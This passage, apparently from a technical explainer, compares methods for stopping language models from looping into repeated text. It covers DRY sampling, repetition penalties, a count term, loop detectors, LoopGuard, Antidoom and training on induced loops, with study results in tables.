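This may be why the frequency penalty did badly in Chen and Wang's tests. A penalty of 0.1, counted over the whole output, cut the number of Llama-3.1-8B's structured outputs that looped to the limit from 54 to 7. But the share of requested items also fell, from 66% to 43%, and only 2 of 45 JSON outputs were valid, down from 6.

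A multiplicative penalty of 1.1 over the last 4,096 tokens did better. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced loops at the limit from 54 to 4, with little change in the share of requested items. In Qwen3-4B, it reduced them from 59 to 22 and raised that share from 34% to 53%. However, when the penalty covered only the last 64 tokens, 98% of the repeated units in the lock test on Qwen3-4B stayed locked.

Stronger penalties can cause the endless output they are meant to prevent. Lazaridis and colleagues asked Gemma 4 E4B to write a Rust program with the multiplicative penalty set to 1.30. In 22 of 30 attempts, the output ran to the length limit while its syntax grew steadily worse. A Rust program may use the command "writeln!" on many lines. The penalty made that command less likely each time, and the model began writing "writable!", which doesn't exist.

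The same setting also distorted ordinary sentences, turning "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". The Rust code was unaffected at 1.15, and the 31-billion-parameter model still worked even at 1.30. But the test used only one programming request, so it doesn't show the safe limit for other tasks.

### DRY: penalizing sequences instead of tokens

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalizes a token only if it would continue a copy of earlier text. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed it in 2024, and llama.cpp and several other programs for running downloadable models now include it.

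Before each new token, DRY compares the end of the text with what came earlier. If the last n tokens have occurred before, DRY lowers the logit of the token that followed them on that occasion:

new logit = z − λ × b^(n − a), if n is at least a

The usual settings are λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and a = 2. Suppose a model has written "The parcel left the depot on Monday." and starts the sentence again. Counting each word as one token, the penalties on the rest of the copy are:

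| Next token of the copy | Matching tokens before it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "parcel" | 1 | none |
| "left" | 2 | 0.8 |
| "the" | 3 | 1.4 |
| "depot" | 4 | 2.45 |
| "on" | 5 | 4.29 |
| "Monday" | 6 | 7.50 |

Subtracting a penalty of 7.5 from a token's logit lowers its probability from 0.99 to about 0.05 if the other logits stay the same. "Monday" keeps its normal logit in a sentence that doesn't copy an earlier one.

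DRY treats line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks as sequence breakers. It never penalizes them, and it stops counting matching tokens when it reaches one. This protects formatting that has to repeat, such as bullet points and speaker names in a dialogue.

In August 2026, Weidmann and colleagues published a controlled study of DRY. In three chat models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, DRY reduced the share of steps that extended a copy of earlier text from 12.4% to 6.5%, while the multiplicative penalty reduced it to 8.3%. A placebo that altered random tokens as often as DRY intervened left the share at 12.1%, so DRY's effect comes from matching sequences, not from disturbing the model.

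In 600 pairs of answers, human readers judged DRY better than no penalty at avoiding loops in 48% of cases, worse in 7%, and tied in the rest. They preferred DRY's formatting to that of a multiplicative penalty of 1.15 in 64% of cases, and the penalty's in 8%.

The researchers also checked whether the methods damage other abilities, using Llama-3-70B. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems:

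| Method | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.95 | 92.1% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 8.61 | 88.4% |
| Ban on repeating any four-token sequence | 8.12 | 81.2% |
| DRY | 8.97 | 92.0% |

The study's first author invented DRY, although a co-author designed and ran the experiments. A more important limitation is that the main tests sampled at a temperature of 1 without truncation and stopped each answer at 256 tokens. They measured mild repetition in short texts and provide little evidence about loops that run for thousands of tokens.

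### Where DRY fails

The breakers that protect formatting also limit DRY's penalty. Suppose a model writes "Status: in transit" on line after line. The colon and the line break cut the text into pieces of one and two tokens, so DRY never finds the two matching tokens it needs before it acts, and the model can repeat the line forever without penalty.

In general, if the longest stretch of a loop without a breaker has g tokens, the penalty can't exceed λ × b^(g − 1 − a), however often the loop repeats. Chen and Wang tested this by inserting a colon at regular intervals into repeated sentences. They took the ones that top-p 0.9 locks and counted how many stayed locked when they added DRY:

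| Tokens between colons | Largest possible penalty | Still locked under DRY |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 98% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 94% |
| 6 | 4.29 | 61% |
| 8 | 13.1 | 0.2% |

Inserting semicolons, which aren't sequence breakers, allowed DRY to stop every sentence from repeating. The same pattern appeared in freely generated text, where all 199 loops that occurred with DRY on, across six models, had at most seven tokens between breakers.

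Models loop most in data records, tables and lists, which are also full of breakers. In Chen and Wang's tests, removing the breakers eliminated the loops but cut the share of valid JSON from 31% to 18% in Qwen3-4B and from 27% to 11% in Llama-3.1-8B. Weidmann and colleagues found that without breakers, DRY penalized a format-required token at 28% of steps, compared with 1.2% with breakers.

### Counting the copies

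Chen and Wang's solution is to count how many times a continuation has occurred, as well as how long the match is. Their count term looks at the last 24 tokens, including any breakers, and finds every earlier place where the same 24 tokens occurred. If the same token followed them c times, and c is at least 2, that token's penalty is

λ × 3^(c − 2)

The penalty is 0.8 when c is 2, and rises to 2.4, 7.2 and 21.6 when c is 3, 4 and 5. In a loop whose unit is eight tokens long, like the parcel sentence with its full stop, the first three copies only supply the 24 tokens to match, so the penalty starts in the sixth copy and reaches 21.6 in the ninth. Breakers do not affect the count. The penalty stops growing only when the loop fills the 4,096 tokens that the method looks back over.

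Chen and Wang compared the methods on 1,800 structured outputs from five models. These are the numbers that contained a loop, and the numbers that looped until they reached the 3,000-token limit:

| Method | Contained a loop | Looped to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 348 | 319 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 |
| DRY with the count term | 34 | 0 |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 |

With the count term, most of the remaining loops ended after five or six copies in the two models for which Chen and Wang report this. The combined method generated text about 5% more slowly than DRY. It also replaced some exact repetition with near-repetition. In Qwen3-4B, repetitive outputs became rarer overall, but the share of outputs with no verbatim loop and mostly near-identical lines rose from 8.9% to 12.2%.

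The same experiments found a cost of DRY that the August study had missed. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, harder than those in GSM8K:

| Model and test | Recommended settings | With DRY |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% |

The losses range from 2.5 to 14.2 points. A derivation has to reuse the same expressions, but DRY penalizes a copy from its third token. In one answer, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final result. On many of the other problems it lost, the model reached the output limit.

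DRY looked back over only 1,024 tokens in the Llama-3-70B test, compared with 4,096 in Chen and Wang's, but this explains only part of why Llama-3-70B lost almost nothing. When Chen and Wang shortened the range to 1,024, Qwen3-4B still scored 9.2 points lower on MATH-500 than without DRY. Larger models may give the correct next symbol a large enough lead over the alternatives that it still ranks first after the penalty, but neither study tested this. The Llama-3-70B result does not justify leaving DRY on by default in small models that solve mathematics problems.

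DRY also prevents copying the user has asked for. On prompts to repeat a given text a certain number of times, it lowered the models' success rate from above 90% to about 10%. In another set of tasks, every record had to include the same note. With DRY, the models inserted extra spaces into later copies, which avoided the penalty but made every record wrong.

With the count term alone, accuracy on the mathematics tests stayed within one point of the recommended settings, and the models regained about half of the requested copying that DRY had prevented. But lists contained more duplicates than with DRY, and for four of the five models the lists covered 4 to 7 points fewer of the requested items. Chen and Wang therefore recommend the combined method for long lists, and the count term alone for reasoning and copying.

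### Warnings and length limits

Operators can also monitor a model's output and intervene when something looks wrong. The simplest safeguard is a length limit, which stops every kind of loop but also cuts off long answers that aren't looping. In one of Chen and Wang's tests, Qwen3-4B had 3,000 tokens to reason and fill in a table or data file. Only 1 of 360 responses contained a loop, but 24% reached the limit without giving an answer. Software that searches for repeated text is more selective, but it can act only after the repetition has started, and it sometimes stops a correct answer, as Cursor did with the run of zeros.

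The detector that Duan and colleagues trained on internal states can act earlier. For each sentence, they averaged the activity of the last layer and gave it to a classifier, which produced a score x. A positive score means that the state resembles a loop. Single scores are unreliable, so they combined them in a cumulative-sum test, a standard way to detect a lasting change in a noisy signal:

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − r)

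Here r is the average score in normal answers. Scores below r pull the total S back towards zero, and scores above it push S up. The alarm sounds when S stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. Suppose r is −1, the threshold is 3, and the test requires three sentences:

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score x | −1.5 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
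| Total S | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The high score at sentence 2 has no effect by itself. The later ones add up, and the alarm sounds at sentence 7.

Dropping the requirement of several sentences in a row let the test catch a few more loops in advance, but it raised the false alarm rate on normal answers from 24–34% to 40–62%, depending on the model.

Even with that requirement, the error rates are too high for many uses. Half of the answers in the test were loops, but loops are much rarer in ordinary use. If 5 in 100 answers loop, a detector that catches 75% of loops and gives false alarms on 28% of normal answers will raise about 30 alarms, fewer than 4 of them correct. The test also measured only prediction. A program could respond to an alarm by inserting an instruction to conclude, but it would usually interrupt a normal answer.

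### Removing the loop from the model's memory

LoopGuard, a method by Xu and colleagues, lets the model continue after a loop but removes part of the repeated text from the model's cache of intermediate results. The text on the screen stays the same, but the model can no longer use the removed part.

LoopGuard checks the last 256 tokens for three signs of a loop: few distinct tokens, text that compresses unusually well, and a run of tokens to which the model gave probabilities above 0.9. It acts when at least two signs are present and a further check confirms that the repetition is persisting. It then keeps the first 32 tokens (which usually contain the start of the instructions), a thin sample of older text, and some recent text without the repeated blocks. If the loop soon returns, it keeps less of the recent text.

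Xu and colleagues tested LoopGuard on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B with prompts they designed to cause loops. Some of these asked the model to draft a text, correct it, expand it and repeat. Under greedy decoding, 94% to 100% of outputs looped without LoopGuard and 1.3% to 2.7% with it. LoopGuard intervened about five times per output, mostly after 800 to 1,300 tokens. Pruning the cache constantly left 80% of outputs looping, so the benefit depends on pruning at the right time.

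For the main result, the researchers counted an output as a loop only if it ran almost to the 2,500-token limit, so they missed text that repeated itself for a while and then ended. They also didn't report whether the finished outputs followed the prompts. On a separate question-answering test, the model's score rose slightly, from 50.5 to 53.6, so the method doesn't seem to damage ordinary answers. The method isn't designed to catch repetition whose wording keeps changing, so it would miss many correction loops.

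### Early training methods

The methods so far don't change the model, so developers have to apply them every time it runs. Developers can instead train the model to loop less.

Unlikelihood training, from 2019, was one of the first such methods. It adds a penalty for giving an unwanted token, such as one that would extend a repetition, a high probability p:

penalty = −ln(1 − p)

The penalty is 0.1 when the model gives a repeated token a probability of 0.1, but 4.6 when the probability is 0.99, so the training acts mainly on high-probability repeats. In experiments by Welleck and colleagues, the training removed about two-thirds of the repetition under greedy decoding.

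DITTO, introduced in the 2022 study that measured self-reinforcement, is designed to reverse that effect. It trains the model on text in which one sentence repeats many times, and teaches it to give each token a fixed fraction of the probability it had in the previous copy. If the fraction is a half, a token with a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after. A model that has learned this becomes more likely to leave a loop each time the sentence repeats.

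Both methods predate reasoning models. They also discourage repetition in general, which could be a problem for a model that has to reuse an expression throughout a proof.

### Antidoom: changing the token that starts the loop

In July 2026, Liquid AI published Antidoom, which trains a model only on the tokens where loops begin. It works in five steps:

1. The model answers difficult mathematics and programming questions at a low temperature, which produces many loops.
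2. A program finds the loops and marks the first token of the first repeat. In "The parcel left the depot on Monday. The parcel left…", this is the second "The".
3. The program looks up which other tokens the model considered likely at that point, such as "It" or "Delivery", and keeps up to 20 sensible ones as preferred alternatives.
4. It limits how often common loop starters such as "Wait", "So" and "the" appear in the training examples, because a model that learns to avoid these words everywhere reasons less well.
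5. Training raises the preferred tokens above the rejected one at that position, and restricts how far the logits of all other tokens can move.

Antidoom changes one choice per example, whereas ordinary preference training compares whole answers and so can change many things at once. Offering several alternatives also makes the model less likely to replace one overused word with another.

Liquid AI reports that loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4% of answers in the early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. Benchmark scores also rose, which the company attributes entirely to the reduction in loops because the training examples contain no new mathematics or programming. For the LFM model, generating 20,000 examples took about an hour on eight GPUs, and training took one to two hours on one GPU.

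Liquid AI recommends stopping training when the preferred tokens win in only 35% of the examples. In its experience, this usually reduces loop rates from 20–30% to 1–2%, while longer training tends to damage the model and often creates new loops. Removing one set of loops can expose others that start with different tokens, so the company sometimes repeats the procedure.

Outside tests by Lazaridis and colleagues support this warning about timing. In those tests, the method removed loops in Qwen3.5-4B but had no net effect in Gemma's E4B, so a developer has to check that it works in a given model and that the answers finish.

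### Creating loops in order to train against them

Reinforcement learning can discourage loops only if they occur during training. If a model loops in 0.5% of its answers and training compares eight answers to each question, only about 4% of these sets of eight will contain a loop. As the model improves, the remaining loops become rarer and harder to train away.

*Qwen-Scope* gets round this by producing loops deliberately. For each question, the model writes all but one of its answers normally. While it writes the last one, the software amplifies the features associated with repetition, which makes a loop likely. Training then compares the answers as usual and makes the looping one less likely. The Qwen team first tried to use features to produce better answers, but amplifying a feature can't solve a problem with many steps. It also sometimes made the text less fluent, which doesn't matter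 in an answer the model is learning to avoid.

The team tested this on three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters, and counted cases of endless repetition on about 10,000 other prompts. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced repetition only a little, while the new method quickly reduced it to a very low level in all three models. Compared with the models before reinforcement learning, scores on a multilingual mathematics test rose by 2 to 6 points, but scores for following instructions fell by 1 to 2 points.

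Antidoom and the Qwen team's method both train models not to repeat text verbatim. To prevent correction loops, training would have to teach a model to try something new or to stop. In the maze experiments, models learned to try something new from training walks that favoured unvisited branches, but a proof has no fixed list of branches to mark as visited. Rewarding a model for admitting that it has not found an answer might teach it to stop.

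### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Kind of loop | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | all | certain to work | no answer |
| Fresh context | mainly verbatim | indirect and mixed | loses the conversation |
| Allow "there is none" | correction | indirect | model may give up too soon |
| Higher temperature | verbatim, but digit loops persist | loops at the limit fell from 54 to 0 of 360 in one model | less complete answers in that model |
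| Penalty on repeated tokens | mainly verbatim | mild settings helped in two models | damaged code and wording at 1.30 |
| DRY | verbatim, few breakers | loops fell from 348 to 167 of 1,800 | 2.5 to 14.2 points on mathematics tests; blocks copying |
| DRY with count term | verbatim | loops fell to 34, none at the limit | same as DRY, and slightly slower |
| Count term alone | verbatim | loops fell to 92, one at the limit | more duplicates in lists than with DRY; blocks some copying |
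| Early warning | sentence loops | predicted 64–76% | false alarms on 24–34% of normal answers |
| LoopGuard | verbatim | loops fell from at least 94% to under 3% in two small models | needs control of the cache |
| Length limit | all | certain to work | cuts off long answers |
| Antidoom | verbatim | developer reports 10.2% to 1.4% and 22.9% to 1%; outside results mixed | overtraining damages the model and brings loops back |
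| Training on deliberate loops | verbatim | large reductions in three models | slightly worse at following instructions |
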